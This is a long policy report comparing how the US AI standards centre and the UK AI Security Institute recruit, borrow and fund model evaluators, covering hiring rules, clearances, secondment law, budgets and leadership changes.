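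Fifteen well-paid experts could make a big difference to a team of 44. Cybersecurity Dive reports that a separate House draft goes further and would provide $300 million over three years and allow salaries above the usual limits. The White House requested $27 million for 2027, close to IFP's limited version, but officials prepared that request before the release of Mythos Preview.

### How a US agency hires

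An ordinary federal hire involves many steps before a manager meets a candidate. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* (2025) sets them out:

1. A hiring committee at the agency approves the vacancy. President Trump introduced this requirement in October 2025, after a hiring freeze that had lasted since January, with exceptions for areas such as national security.
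2. Staff work out which tasks and skills the job involves, or confirm an existing analysis, and then advertise it on USAJOBS, the federal jobs website.
3. Applicants send a résumé and see four essay questions. One asks how they would advance the president's executive orders and policy priorities.
4. The personnel office checks eligibility, including citizenship, and rejects anyone ineligible, however well qualified.
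5. It checks experience and gives at least one technical or alternative assessment. Agencies may no longer rank people by their own ratings of their skills.
6. Under a system called the "rule of many", the agency sets a passing score and sends the manager the names of those who reach it. Military veterans receive preference.
7. The manager interviews some of them and makes an offer.

OPM's *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals* put the average time to hire at 101 days in the 2024 fiscal year and set a target of 80. A security clearance can take another two to six months or longer, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*, an analysis of the new programme. Agencies can grant interim clearances to let people start sooner, but they do so inconsistently. A researcher with a competing offer from a developer is unlikely to wait six months for a job that pays less than half as much.

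Direct-hire authority removes part of this process by letting an agency appoint any qualified applicant without scoring and ranking the others or giving veterans preference. OPM's *Direct Hire Authority* lists a government-wide authority for AI jobs that began in December 2023 and runs until the end of 2028, unless OPM ends it earlier. The agency still has to advertise the job publicly, check citizenship and qualifications, and consider displaced federal employees. Direct hire does not speed up security clearance or raise pay.

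The US centre has used it. In a notice for its Frontier Assessment team, which measures the general abilities of American and foreign models, NIST said that it faced a "severe shortage of candidates". That phrase is one of the legal grounds for direct hire, so it is weaker evidence of a shortage than it looks. The remaining requirements were still considerable:

- Applicants had to fit their experience onto two pages, because NIST would not read a third.
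- They needed at least a year of specialised experience, and could not use education as a substitute. Doctoral research might count as experience, but the degree itself did not.
- They had to show evidence of "customer service" as well as technical skill.
- They did not have to answer the essay questions, and NIST would not score the answers, but they had to certify that they had not used AI to write them.
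- Successful candidates had to pass a drug test and disclose their finances.

The job was also insecure. NIST could extend the appointment for up to four years without another competition, but it could require a one-year trial period, after which the job would end unless the government certified in writing that keeping the person served the public interest. Someone with a mortgage and a secure university job would probably mind this, though someone who intends to stay for two years may not.

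The "excepted service" is a set of federal jobs filled outside the competitive process. Under one branch, called Schedule A, an agency can approach particular people and appoint them without ranking applicants. The Tech Force uses this route. Applications for its first group closed on 2 February 2026, and officials reportedly hoped to have people at work in March. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the assessments need to add only a few weeks, so clearance becomes the main delay. People from AI companies may also have to give up shares or wait for a review by an ethics office.

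Excepted posts do not automatically lead to permanent ones, so an agency can hire an expert quickly and then lose them when their term ends because permanent hiring is slower. Newhouse (2026) reported in *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* that a new House bill would give Tech Force members a faster way to stay on after their two years.

Salvador and colleagues propose copying a Pentagon programme for hiring experts outside the normal rules and paying them above the normal range. Their version would let each agency appoint up to 20 AI experts. It would address both hiring speed and pay, which direct hire cannot do.

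### How the UK institute hires

The UK institute's hiring process resembles a technology company's. Candidates go through up to six stages: an application review, a short call, a technical assessment, a research interview, a behavioural interview, and a final interview with senior leaders. They may use AI to help with the application, as long as everything in it is true and comes from their own experience. The institute also wants to hire people who can direct AI agents and check their work, so allowing AI use is consistent with its aims.

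The institute takes applicants "across a range of experience levels" and treats publications, blog posts and other public work as evidence of ability. A former employee of an AI developer and a self-taught researcher with a strong project can apply through the same form. Some staff can work from government offices outside London, in cities such as Edinburgh, Bristol and Salford, although the institute asks for three days a week in person.

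The institute's six hiring stages can still take a long time, and it does not promise a timetable. Its advantage lies less in speed than in having researchers assess candidates' research. The American process, even under direct hire, begins with a personnel office checking a two-page résumé against general federal standards.

### Citizenship and clearance

The US centre employs only American citizens, so its San Francisco office cannot hire a permanent resident who lives nearby and has worked at OpenAI for years. The UK institute tells applicants that it may be able to hire people of any nationality, including those who do not meet the standard civil-service rules. Those rules admit Commonwealth citizens with the right to work in Britain, so a Canadian may face a lower barrier than an American.

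Security checks narrow both pools further. Everyone at the UK institute must pass a criminal-record check and baseline vetting before they start. The institute also has a "strong preference" for people who could obtain counter-terrorist clearance. Applicants for that clearance are normally expected to have lived in the UK for about three years, so new arrivals may be able to test models but not see everything their colleagues can. Some posts need higher clearance, which the institute states in the job advertisement.

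For at least one cyber post at the US centre, NIST required applicants to already hold a top-secret clearance with access to sensitive intelligence, which is much stricter than asking them to apply for one after an offer. People can get this clearance only if an agency or contractor sponsors them, so in practice the rule limits the job to people from the military, the intelligence agencies and their contractors. The Bay Area's AI companies employ some of these people, but most of the companies' researchers could not apply.

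Canada, France and South Korea fall between these two approaches. Canada's public service gives preference to veterans, citizens and permanent residents in open competitions but can appoint others. France generally reserves permanent civil-service posts for European nationals, and the most sensitive ones for French citizens, while Inria can recruit researchers from anywhere. South Korean law lets agencies appoint foreigners outside fields such as national security, and the country's institute is housed in a laboratory rather than an ordinary ministry. In all three countries, classified work can exclude people whom the general rules would admit.

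A citizens-only rule would affect the six cities very differently. Developers do not publish the citizenship of their research staff, so the shares below are guesses. They are based on the assumptions that Bay Area and London laboratories recruit heavily from abroad, that many immigrants in North America eventually become citizens, and that Korean companies hire mostly Koreans.

| City | Relevant pool | Share a citizens-only rule would exclude | People left |
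|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | 1,400–5,600 | 40–60% | 560–3,360 |
| London | 500–2,000 | 50–70% | 150–1,000 |
| Seoul | 200–900 | 5–15% | 170–855 |
| Paris | 200–800 | 30–50% | 100–560 |
| Toronto | 100–400 | 30–50% | 50–280 |
| Montreal | 50–300 | 30–50% | 25–210 |

Britain would lose more from such a rule than the United States does. With 150 eligible people in London and one in ten willing to join, the UK institute could find only 15 locally who had experience with large models. The Bay Area has so many researchers that between 280 and 1,120 would remain even if the rule excluded 80% of them, well above the guess.

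The US centre's present budget of $10 million pays for about 22 staff after other costs, and perhaps half of them need experience with large models. If all of that half came from the Bay Area, between 0.3% and 2% of the eligible people there would have to accept. A centre with $84 million would need about 92 people with that experience, or between 3% and 16% of the same pool. At the top of that range, the salary limit, the months of waiting and the one-year trial could leave posts empty.

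## Borrowing staff from laboratories and universities

A government that cannot match an AI developer's salary can try to borrow someone on secondment, which lets a person work for the government temporarily while keeping a job elsewhere. If the home employer keeps paying, the person takes no pay cut and the government may get an evaluator for less than the full cost of a post. American law makes this fairly easy for a Stanford professor but very hard for an OpenAI employee.

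The table lists the main routes in the United States and Britain. It gives the usual terms for guest researchers, associates and British secondees, but individual agreements vary.

| Route | Who pays | Who directs the work | How long | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act (US) | agency, home employer or both | agency | up to 2 years, plus 2 more | company staff, students, staff of foreign universities |
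| NIST guest researcher (US) | often the home employer or a grant | NIST and the guest, by agreement | by agreement | people without a sponsor or other income |
| PREP (US) | university, from a NIST award | NIST with the university | depends on the post | people outside universities with an award |
| National Academies associateship (US) | NIST | a NIST scientist | about 2 years | non-citizens and most senior researchers |
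| Tech Force (US) | host agency | agency head or a deputy | 1 to 2 years | anyone who needs to keep a company salary |
| Special government employee (US) | agency, home employer or both | agency | up to 130 days a year | people needed full-time |
| Secondment (UK) | home employer, often repaid by the department | department | usually up to 2 years | people who fail vetting |

### Professors on loan to a US agency

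The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA) lets a federal agency take on someone who still works for another organisation. The current regulation, eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)*, lists the eligible employers: state, local and tribal governments, universities, federally funded research centres, associations of state or local governments and officials, and certain non-profits. For-profit companies are not on the list, and Partnership for Public Service's *The Benefits, Challenges and Potential of Federal Public-Private Talent Exchanges* confirms that the Act does not cover the private sector.

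A university qualifies only if it is American and accredited, so the US centre could borrow staff from Berkeley but not from Oxford or the University of Toronto. A non-profit qualifies only if one of its main functions is to provide research, advice or similar services to governments or universities "concerned with public management". METR, a testing non-profit in Berkeley, might have to argue that its work fits that phrase. To be certified, it would send its founding documents and proof of non-profit status to the borrowing agency, and other agencies could then accept the same certification.

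The person must also have held a career post with the home employer for at least 90 days. OPM's guidance page *Intergovernment Personnel Act* excludes students working as research or teaching assistants. That is a loss for AI evaluation, because a good doctoral student may have more recent hands-on experience with large models than the professor.

The terms are generous for those who qualify. The agency and the university negotiate how to split the cost, and the agency can pay all, some or none of it. A professor who stays on the university payroll keeps their university salary, even if it is above the $197,200 federal limit. The agency does not need OPM's approval, and the assignment can be part-time or intermittent. A borrowed professor can lead a project, assign tasks and set deadlines, but cannot give colleagues their annual ratings or discipline them.

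An assignment lasts up to two years, and the agency can extend it by two more. After four continuous years the person must return to the home employer for at least 12 months. Either side can end the arrangement at any time, and it ends automatically if the person leaves the university. OPM also tells agencies not to offer permanent jobs to the people they borrow, because the programme is not meant for career changes. This would apply even to an excellent red-teamer borrowed by the US centre.

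Borrowing staff may not save the centre much money. OPM says the side that benefits more should bear more of the cost, which here would usually be the government. A university might lend someone for free to gain contacts and experience, but it would still have to find someone else to teach. The Institute for Progress counts IPA assignments among the "piecemeal solutions" that could help the centre for a few months, but thinks they would not be enough even for its limited version. It puts free loans from other federal agencies in the same group. These loans have one clear advantage, since a cyber specialist from an intelligence agency probably already has a clearance.

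### Guests, university staff and associates at NIST

NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, from December 2025, offered guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with non-profits alongside ordinary federal jobs. Guest researchers work with NIST's scientists without joining its staff. The invitation did not specify pay, term or number of places, so it is unclear how many guests the centre could take.

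Some foreigners might be able to join the centre as guests, because NIST states its citizenship rule for employment there and guests are not employees. They would still need NIST's permission to enter its buildings and use its systems, and would be unlikely to see classified results.

Under the Professional Research Experience Program (PREP), NIST gives a university an award, and the university employs people to work on joint projects. These people are not on the federal payroll, but their work may have little to do with testing models. In April 2026, George Washington University's *PREP Research Associate* (2026) advertised a post supporting NIST's AI research and evaluation programmes. The work consisted of finishing publications, sorting public comments, and analysing legislation and media reports. The post called for a bachelor's degree in social science or a related subject. Someone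 in that job could free a scientist from paperwork, but should not be counted as another model evaluator.

The National Academies, which advises the US government on science, runs research associateships at federal laboratories. At NIST these are normally two-year posts for people who have recently finished a doctorate, and they are open only to US citizens. NIST said in September 2026 that the centre's Applied Systems team took part, with application rounds in February and August. That team studies how people use AI in real settings and whether its measurements are valid. The other five teams, including those for cyber and agent security, did not mention associates. Because it has only two application rounds a year, the programme suits long research projects better than evaluating a model due for release next month.

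These programmes all draw mainly on universities, so they reach few of the people who work on the newest models.

### The ban on outside pay

Section 209 of Title 18, the federal criminal code, prevents the simplest kind of secondment from a developer, in which the company keeps paying the person's salary for their government work. Under OpenJurist's *18 U.S.C. § 209*, an executive branch employee may not accept a salary, or any addition to one, from anyone but the US government as payment for government work. A company that pays it also commits an offence.

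If a frontier developer pays a researcher $500,000 and the US centre offers $197,200, the developer cannot cover the $302,800 difference. *Supplementation of Salary*, an archived ethics guide for federal staff, gives a nearly identical example, in which a highly paid executive who joins the government cannot let a former employer make up the difference in pay.

Renaming the payment does not necessarily make it legal. In *Paid Leave of Absence Prohibited by 18 U.S.C. § 209* (1985), the Office of Government Ethics, which interprets these rules, considered a nominee who was to receive money from a corporation while in office. It found that the nominee's continuing ties to the company made the package look like paid leave rather than ordinary severance. The payments therefore appeared to supplement a government salary, which the law forbids. A real severance payment for past work might have been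 acceptable.

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) allows a university to share the cost of a professor it lends to the government, so cost-sharing does not violate section 209, which bans outside pay for federal work. Borrowed professors are still subject to that ban, so a private bonus on top of the agreed pay could break the law.

The ban has several other exceptions, and some of them could matter for AI evaluation:

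- An employee may stay in a former employer's genuine pension, profit-sharing or stock-bonus plan. This helps people whose pay consists largely of shares, although owning those shares can create a separate conflict of interest.
- The ban does not apply to people who work for the government without pay. Other laws restrict when an agency may accept free work, so an agency cannot rely on this exception freely.
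- It does not apply to special government employees, a legal category for people expected to serve no more than 130 days in a year.
- It allows companies to keep paying staff whom they lend under Chapter 37 of Title 5, the Information Technology Exchange Program.

The last exception, set out in govinfo's *Information Technology Exchange Program*, the text of that law, lets agencies lend staff to companies and companies lend staff to agencies. But Congress gave the programme only five years, and the authority to start new loans appears to have lapsed in 2007. The Pentagon has a newer exchange with industry. Salvador and colleagues propose extending it to AI jobs across the government, since so many AI experts work in the private sector. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, so it could use the exchange only if Congress extended it.

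Special government employees are a more practical option. The 130 days they can work in a year are about half of a full-time job, and a developer could legally go on paying someone who spent that half advising the US centre. Salvador and colleagues want to build a "Tech Force Reserve" on this basis, starting with a $100 million programme at the Pentagon, and say the department could run a smaller pilot under existing law. A cyber expert could help design a test in a few weeks, but running a testing team this way would be harder. Special government employees would also generally have to stay out of decisions that affected their other employer.

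### The US Tech Force

OPM launched the US Tech Force in December 2025 with 29 partner companies, including OpenAI, Google Public Sector, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. By June 2026 there were 37, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Expands Tech Force With 9 New Industry Partners*. OPM did not name Anthropic as a partner in either announcement.

Agencies directly hire most of the recruits, who are early-career staff. The partner companies offer them training and agree to consider them for jobs afterwards. OPM says the companies will also nominate their own employees for temporary service. These are mainly experienced managers who are to lead the early-career staff.

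Section 209 shapes the terms for those managers. According to the Institute for Law & AI, people whom the companies nominate must take unpaid leave or resign while they work for the government. Tech Force expects them to be able to keep shares and options due to them later, but companies have to review each case, and an agency's ethics office may have to as well. So a manager on leave has a job to return to but loses the company salary for up to two years, and this loss is usually largest for the most experienced people.

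The programme has grown more slowly than OPM planned. OPM wanted the first full group of 1,000 by September 2026. In May, it had made about 200 hires, of whom around ten had started work. About 60 were at work in June, according to FedScoop's *OPM wants to leverage talent exchanges that would place feds in industry*. In November, OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said the programme had reached roughly 500 engineers (FedScoop, *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers*, 2026).

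Dawn Zimmer, chief information officer at the Department of Energy, said that her personnel office might need a month to bring in new people even if OPM found them for her. Tech Force can appoint people without ranking all the applicants, so other steps would take up that month. Pete Waterman, who directs a federal programme that approves cloud services, wrote in a post that the preference for military veterans had made hiring difficult, and he was temporarily put on leave afterwards.

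Still, 500 people in eleven months compares well with earlier efforts. The Biden administration's AI Talent Surge hired about 250 in a year, and the US Digital Corps, a similar fellowship, had 70 fellows in its 2024 group. If a government could assign a twentieth of those 500 to model evaluation, it would gain 25 people, about as many as the US centre can now afford.

The Institute for Law & AI notes that the Tech Force programme's list of project types does not include AI evaluation, though the institute thinks such work would fit. FedScoop's *Cisco, Scale AI among new batch of Tech Force partners* reports that an executive order in June 2026 required the programme to expand its recruitment of cybersecurity specialists within 60 days, which is a little closer to evaluation work.

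The larger problem is that agencies pay for their own Tech Force staff, so a fellow earning $150,000 would draw on the US centre's budget just as an ordinary employee would. Salvador and colleagues suggest that Congress provide $50 million to cover a third of every fellow's salary. Ten fellows at $150,000 would then cost the centre $1 million a year instead of $1.5 million. Tech Force helps agencies that have money but cannot find people quickly, and the US centre is not in that position.

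### Has a developer lent anyone to an evaluation team?

In June 2026, the first manager to join Tech Force from a company began work at OPM rather than the US centre. OPM did not immediately name the manager's company. The accounts of Tech Force from OPM and FedScoop do not describe any frontier developer lending staff to a team that tests AI models.

The UK institute has senior people from AI developers, but it describes them as former staff. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from Google DeepMind and, before that, OpenAI. Unlike someone on secondment, a person who leaves a developer for a government job has no guaranteed post to return to and no longer reports to the developer.

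A developer may still have lent an evaluator to a government, since a secondment is a private agreement that neither side has to announce. But if developers regularly supplied staff to either team, recruiters would probably mention it, and the American rules on pay are a good reason to expect such loans to be rare in the United States.

### Secondees and professors in Britain

British rules are much more permissive. The home organisation normally remains the secondee's employer and continues to pay them, and the department repays whatever share of the cost the two agree on. Civil servants direct the secondee's day-to-day work. Departments usually have to recruit through open competition, but they can generally bring in a secondee for up to two years without one.

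Britain has no general equivalent of section 209. Accountancy and consulting firms have lent staff to government departments for decades, sometimes for free. A frontier developer could therefore lend a researcher to the UK institute and keep paying a salary several times the institute's £145,000 limit. This might create a conflict of interest, because the institute tests the developer's models.

Joint university posts raise fewer difficulties. The university continues to employ the researcher, and the government typically pays for an agreed share of their time. Yarin Gal, who leads a machine-learning group at Oxford, became research director of the taskforce that preceded the UK institute in 2023 and kept his university post. This can be cheap. If an experienced professor earns £100,000 and spends two days a week at the institute, the government pays £40,000 plus employment costs, which is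 less than the salary of the institute's most junior research engineers. The government also gets some contact with the professor's students.

Advisers commit less time. The AI Security Institute has an advisory board of national security and machine-learning leaders, including Yoshua Bengio, who lives in Montreal. A board member can judge whether a research plan is sensible, and distance matters little for that. But someone who joins occasional meetings will not run tests or read thousands of transcripts, so it makes little sense to count an advisory board as part of a team's testing capacity.

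### Paying outsiders to do the work

A government can also leave researchers in their current jobs and pay for the research. With a grant, a university or non-profit chooses its own question within a theme the government sets. With a contract, the government specifies what it wants, such as a set of chemistry questions or a simulated network.

Contracting the work out avoids most of the obstacles to hiring. Researchers on a contract keep their pay and do not become federal employees, so section 209 does not cover their salaries, and an American agency that hires only citizens need not apply that rule to them. A university in Paris can do the work as easily as one in London if the terms of the grant allow it.

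The UK institute says it can mobilise more than £15 million in grants, but does not say over what period. If a university researcher costs £120,000 a year including overheads, £15 million would pay for at most 125 researcher-years, slightly more than the institute's own technical staff of about 100 works in a year. The grants would therefore add substantially to the team's capacity if spent within two or three years, but only modestly if spread over ten.

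The US centre has far less to spend. Under the Institute for Progress's 10% allocation for contracts and grants, a $15 million budget would provide about $1.3 million, the cost of fewer than four staff. The $84 million budget would provide about $7 million, enough for 20. The institute also supports a bill to create a NIST Foundation, a non-profit through which companies and philanthropists could pay for fellowships and joint projects. That might help, though some of the money would come from the industry whose models the centre tests.

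The Institute for Progress thinks researchers outside government can do much of the work on hidden backdoors and on how well models resist attack, because these are open research problems. Outsiders can also build benchmarks, as Scale AI did with its chemistry test for the US centre. Testing an unreleased model is harder to delegate, because the developer has to trust the outsiders with the model and classified threat information may have to stay inside government.

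A government that contracts out evaluations still needs experts on its own payroll. They have to know which test to order, notice when a contractor has made it too easy, and decide whether a surprising score is real.

### What short stays cost

Borrowing staff works best when a government needs one particular skill soon. The government can bring in someone who was working on current models last month, and the agreement may take weeks, while an ordinary federal hire takes more than three months. The person may also return later with newer knowledge, which a permanent evaluator who left industry five years ago may lack.

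Waiting for a security clearance can take away much of this advantage. If a clearance takes six months, someone on a one-year posting can't do classified work for half of it. The wait takes up a quarter of a two-year posting and an eighth of a full four-year IPA assignment. Interim clearances reduce the loss, but a stay of less than a year is hardly worth arranging for classified work unless the person already has a clearance.

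Turnover also makes work harder for the permanent staff, because people who leave take with them knowledge they rarely write down properly, such as why an earlier test gave misleading results or which settings make a model perform at its best. A team could manage this if perhaps a quarter of its members were on loan and the rest stayed longer, but if nearly everyone were on loan, it would have to keep relearning its own methods.

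The United States could keep more of its temporary staff. The Institute for Law & AI suggests an executive order that would give people who complete Tech Force up to three years to apply for permanent federal jobs without competing against the public. That would help those who go back to industry and then change their minds, but it would not help with IPA staff.

Part-time loans avoid some of the turnover because a professor can stay involved for years without giving up a laboratory. They also make location more important, since a researcher might move to another country for a two-year posting but is unlikely to do so for two days a week. The UK institute can share staff with Oxford, and the US centre's San Francisco office could do the same with Berkeley or Stanford. A government without a strong university nearby can still award grants and hold video calls, but it will find it much harder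 to have an experienced scientist work on site every week.

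## London and the Bay Area

The Bay Area probably has about three times as many people with large-model experience as London, but the government team that draws on it is much smaller than the UK's. The UK institute had about 200 staff in mid-2026, more than 100 of them technical. The US centre, which has an office in downtown San Francisco, doesn't publish its staff numbers, but the best estimate is about 30. The supply of nearby talent therefore probably doesn't determine the size of a team.

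### How the UK institute reached 100 technical staff

When Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, arrived in June 2023 to chair the taskforce that became the institute, Britain's science department employed about 1,500 civil servants. Only one, Nitarshan Rajkumar, was a frontier AI researcher, according to the taskforce's first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). Rajkumar had paused a PhD to join in April. The taskforce did have money, though. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament that September said the government had already announced £100 million to set it up.

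The institute's progress reports and a later job advertisement show how the team grew.

| Date | Technical researchers | Combined experience of frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | 3 years |
| September 2023 | no figure | over 50 years |
| October 2023 | no figure | 150 years |
| Early 2024 | 23 | 168 years |
| May 2024 | over 30 | no figure |
| June 2026 | over 100 | no figure |

Hogarth chose years of experience as the main measure of progress, which makes the early team look stronger than it was. The team's 168 years in early 2024 average about seven per researcher, so the average member would have started around 2017, before anyone had built a modern large language model. Much of that experience must have been in machine learning more broadly. The number of researchers is a better guide. In his third progress report, *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) reported 23 researchers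 and set a target of 50 to 60 by the end of the year. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) put the team at over 30 that May.

The team has grown steadily, gaining almost three technical staff a month over the first eight months and again between May 2024 and June 2026. At that rate it would have reached about 50 by the end of 2024, the low end of Hogarth's target. But keeping up that rate takes more hiring as the team grows, because a larger team loses more people. If staff stay for two years on average, a team of 30 has to replace 15 people a year, and a team of 100 has to replace 50.

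Hogarth found that the hardest part of the job was persuading leading researchers to join the government. In its second report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) admitted that it could not compete on pay. On a trip to the Bay Area, Hogarth learned that researchers there had been telling people they knew to join, so the London team was recruiting through their networks from the beginning.

In 2024 the institute gained a faster way to hire, in addition to public advertisements. It had told the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil-service recruitment, that AI researchers expect to start work about a week after applying. The Commission can exempt posts from the usual open competition, and it granted the institute a "class approval", which *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes. Under a class approval, the Commission agrees in advance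 to a type of post and a way of assessing candidates, including technical and behavioural interviews. The institute can then appoint people within those limits without asking permission for each one. The Commission monitored the results and later let the department make more of these appointments.

The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 people the AI Security Institute appointed this way, with notification dates from April to October 2025. The list covers people with a director's grade or pay, but several of the 15 are research or software engineers, presumably included because of their salaries. *Director AISI*, the institute's June 2026 advertisement for its next director, offered £100,000 to £162,500, so an engineer at the technical pay ceiling of £145,000 could earn more than the director.

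All 15 were temporary appointments of 24 months. None was a secondment, although the Commission's list does include secondments, such as lawyers and academics borrowed by other departments. The list omits people whose names are confidential and those in lower pay bands, but it is still fairly good evidence that the institute was not relying on senior staff lent by developers. The early taskforce had borrowed people, but the two secondees it named came from a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project.

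These 15 appointments have two-year terms, so they will end during 2027 unless the institute extends them or the appointees win longer-term posts. The appointees make up about a seventh of the institute's technical staff and include its head of alignment and its chief information security officer.

### Where its researchers came from

The table covers nine people who led or shaped the institute's technical work and whose previous employer or university is public. Their home addresses are not public, so the last column is a guess based on where they worked.

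| Person | Role | Came from | Probable home when hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | the department's first frontier AI researcher | doctoral study | Britain |
| Yarin Gal | research director | University of Oxford | Oxford area |
| David Krueger | helped plan the research | University of Cambridge | Cambridge area |
| Jade Leung | chief technology officer until September 2026 | OpenAI | unclear, perhaps San Francisco |
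| Rumman Chowdhury | research director | Humane Intelligence, a US non-profit | United States |
| Geoffrey Irving | research director, then chief scientist | Google DeepMind | London |
| Chris Summerfield | research director | University of Oxford | Oxford area |
| Xander Davies | red-team leader | Harvard University | United States |
| Adam Beaumont | interim director, 2025–26 | GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency | Britain, outside London |

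London clearly supplied only one of the nine, Irving. Five came from elsewhere in Britain, two from the United States, and Leung could have come from either country. London had a suitable chief scientist because DeepMind, a local company, had already attracted Irving from California, where he had worked at Google Brain and OpenAI.

If "local" includes Oxford and Cambridge, the city's talent cluster looks much more important. Four of the nine were academics, counting one doctoral student, who could join without moving far, and Gal kept his Oxford post. Only Irving and Leung came straight from frontier developers. Universities therefore mattered more to the institute's early leadership than London's developer offices did, which is surprising given the companies in the city.

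Nine well-known people are a poor sample of more than 100, since governments announce their most impressive hires. The other evidence is weaker. In September 2023 the taskforce listed places where its researchers had gained experience, including DeepMind, Microsoft and three Bay Area safety groups: the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. But a British researcher could have spent a few months at any of the three. By May 2024 the institute described its team as drawn from across the world. A sizeable minority of staff probably moved to Britain for the job, though nobody has published the share.

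Some early recruits did not stay long. Krueger went back to academia after six months. Chowdhury, whose appointment the taskforce announced in October 2023, had given up the role by February. Famous recruits who leave early can still be useful if they make the next person easier to hire. Hogarth recalled that a potential recruit in July 2023 doubted the taskforce would ever get someone like Irving, and about six months later it had hired Irving himself.

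### The San Francisco office and the new leadership

In May 2024 the institute announced an office in San Francisco, so that it could hire on both sides of the Atlantic. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reported that the office would open that summer with a research director and a technical team. The British office could, at least in principle, hire a French or Indian researcher living in San Francisco, whom the US centre has to turn away.

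The San Francisco office does not appear to have become a large part of the team. The AI Security Institute's 2026 research advertisement offered places in London and other British cities, and the institute does not mention San Francisco in its account of its staff and resources. Most of the team's growth since 2024 has probably come from people who already lived in Britain or were willing to move there.

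The institute then changed most of its leaders within about a year. Its founding director, Oliver Ilott, became the science department's interim director general for AI in August 2025, according to his government biography, *Ollie Ilott*. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that Beaumont would take over. In June 2026 the institute advertised for two equal leaders: a director, responsible for policy, national security and operations, and a chief research officer. In its advertisement for the second post, *Chief Research Officer*, the AI Security Institute asked for candidates with a significant body of original work in frontier AI.

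In August 2026, UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* reported that Henry de Zoete would be director and Nate Burnikell chief strategy officer. De Zoete is a technology entrepreneur who helped to set up the institute. He has also been a political adviser and was digital director of the Vote Leave campaign (Trendall, *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*, 2026). Burnikell is a civil servant who had worked for the institute since it was a taskforce. According to his government biography, *Nate Burnikell*, he led its research and evaluation teams.

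Leung stepped down as chief technology officer and as the prime minister's AI adviser at the end of September. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) gives personal circumstances as the reason. She remains involved as vice-chair and has a part-time fellowship at Stanford. Brigit Goebelbecker, who had worked on the institute's strategy for two years, was due to leave in October to run a research charity, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*.

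None of these announcements named a chief research officer. The two directors at the end of November, de Zoete and Burnikell, had both built their careers in government and business rather than AI research. This may not affect the tests much while experienced scientists run them, but it could affect recruitment if researchers join partly to work with people like Irving and Leung.

The institute also had trouble that autumn getting access to models, one of its main attractions for recruits. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days. A long interruption would have left Britain with a large team and much less to test, however much talent London had.

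### The two budgets

Published comparisons of the UK and US budgets differ because they count different US funding. ABC News says the US centre's $10 million a year is about one-eighth of what the UK institute gets. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026, says the UK institute gets almost six times as much as the US centre, which puts the US budget at just over one-sixth of the UK's.

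| Comparison | American money | British money | British money as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC News, November 2026 | $10 million yearly allocation | about $80 million a year, implied | about 8 |
| Transformer, July 2026 | about $15 million: the allocation plus half of a two-year, $10 million loan | almost $90 million a year, implied | almost 6 |
| The institute's own figure against the allocation alone | $10 million | £66 million a year, about $89 million | about 9 |

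The UK institute reports funding of £66 million per financial year (April to March). At the exchange rate The Star used, that is about $89 million, or 5.9 times $15 million, which fits Transformer's figure. ABC News's one-eighth slightly overstates the American centre's relative funding, perhaps because of rounding or a different exchange rate. Transformer's comparison is better for 2026, because the centre could also spend the loan on staff. But a two-year loan would not cover a four-year appointment, so $10 million is closer to what the centre can count on.

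The Star also mentions £360 million of government money for the UK institute. At £66 million a year, that would last more than five years, so it is almost certainly a total for several years, and comparing it with one year of American funding would be misleading.

Neither ratio includes computing. The UK institute has priority access to public computing programmes worth more than £1.5 billion, which it lists separately from its £66 million, so the real difference in resources is probably larger than sixfold.

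### Who works at the US centre

The US centre did attract at least one of the Bay Area's best-known researchers, Paul Christiano, who was its head of AI safety in July 2026. He had run the language-model alignment team at OpenAI and co-founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit in Berkeley. He had also been on the British taskforce's first advisory board, in 2023, and his non-profit's testing group was one of the taskforce's first partners. Transformer reports that the US centre's staff are widely regarded as among the strongest technical talent in Washington, so its problem is more the number of staff than their quality.

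The best clue to the US centre's headcount is Transformer's statement that the UK institute has more than three times as many staff. If Transformer counted all 200 people at the UK institute, the US centre had at most 66. If it used the figure of about 100, which newspapers often give for the whole institute but which matches only the technical staff, the US centre had at most 33.

The lower figure is much more plausible. Sixty people would cost about $21 million a year at the Institute for Progress's rate, and the centre's $15 million would cover at most about 43. The centre therefore probably had between 25 and 45 people in mid-2026, most likely about 30. It may also have had guests or borrowed staff whom other organisations paid.

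The team may well be smaller now. ABC News reports departures but doesn't say how many people left. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials, a tenth of a team of 30, from the centre to the White House. A month later, ABC News said officials were informally reporting to a White House office, which may be a milder version of the same plan.

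The centre had three heads in about four months of 2026. In April, the administration removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Chris Fall replaced him and resigned in July. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that officials had seen Fall's appointment as temporary from the start. Fall had run science programmes at the Energy Department and held senior posts in naval research, but he was not an AI researcher. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then also became acting head of the centre. Officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but still had not done so in November.

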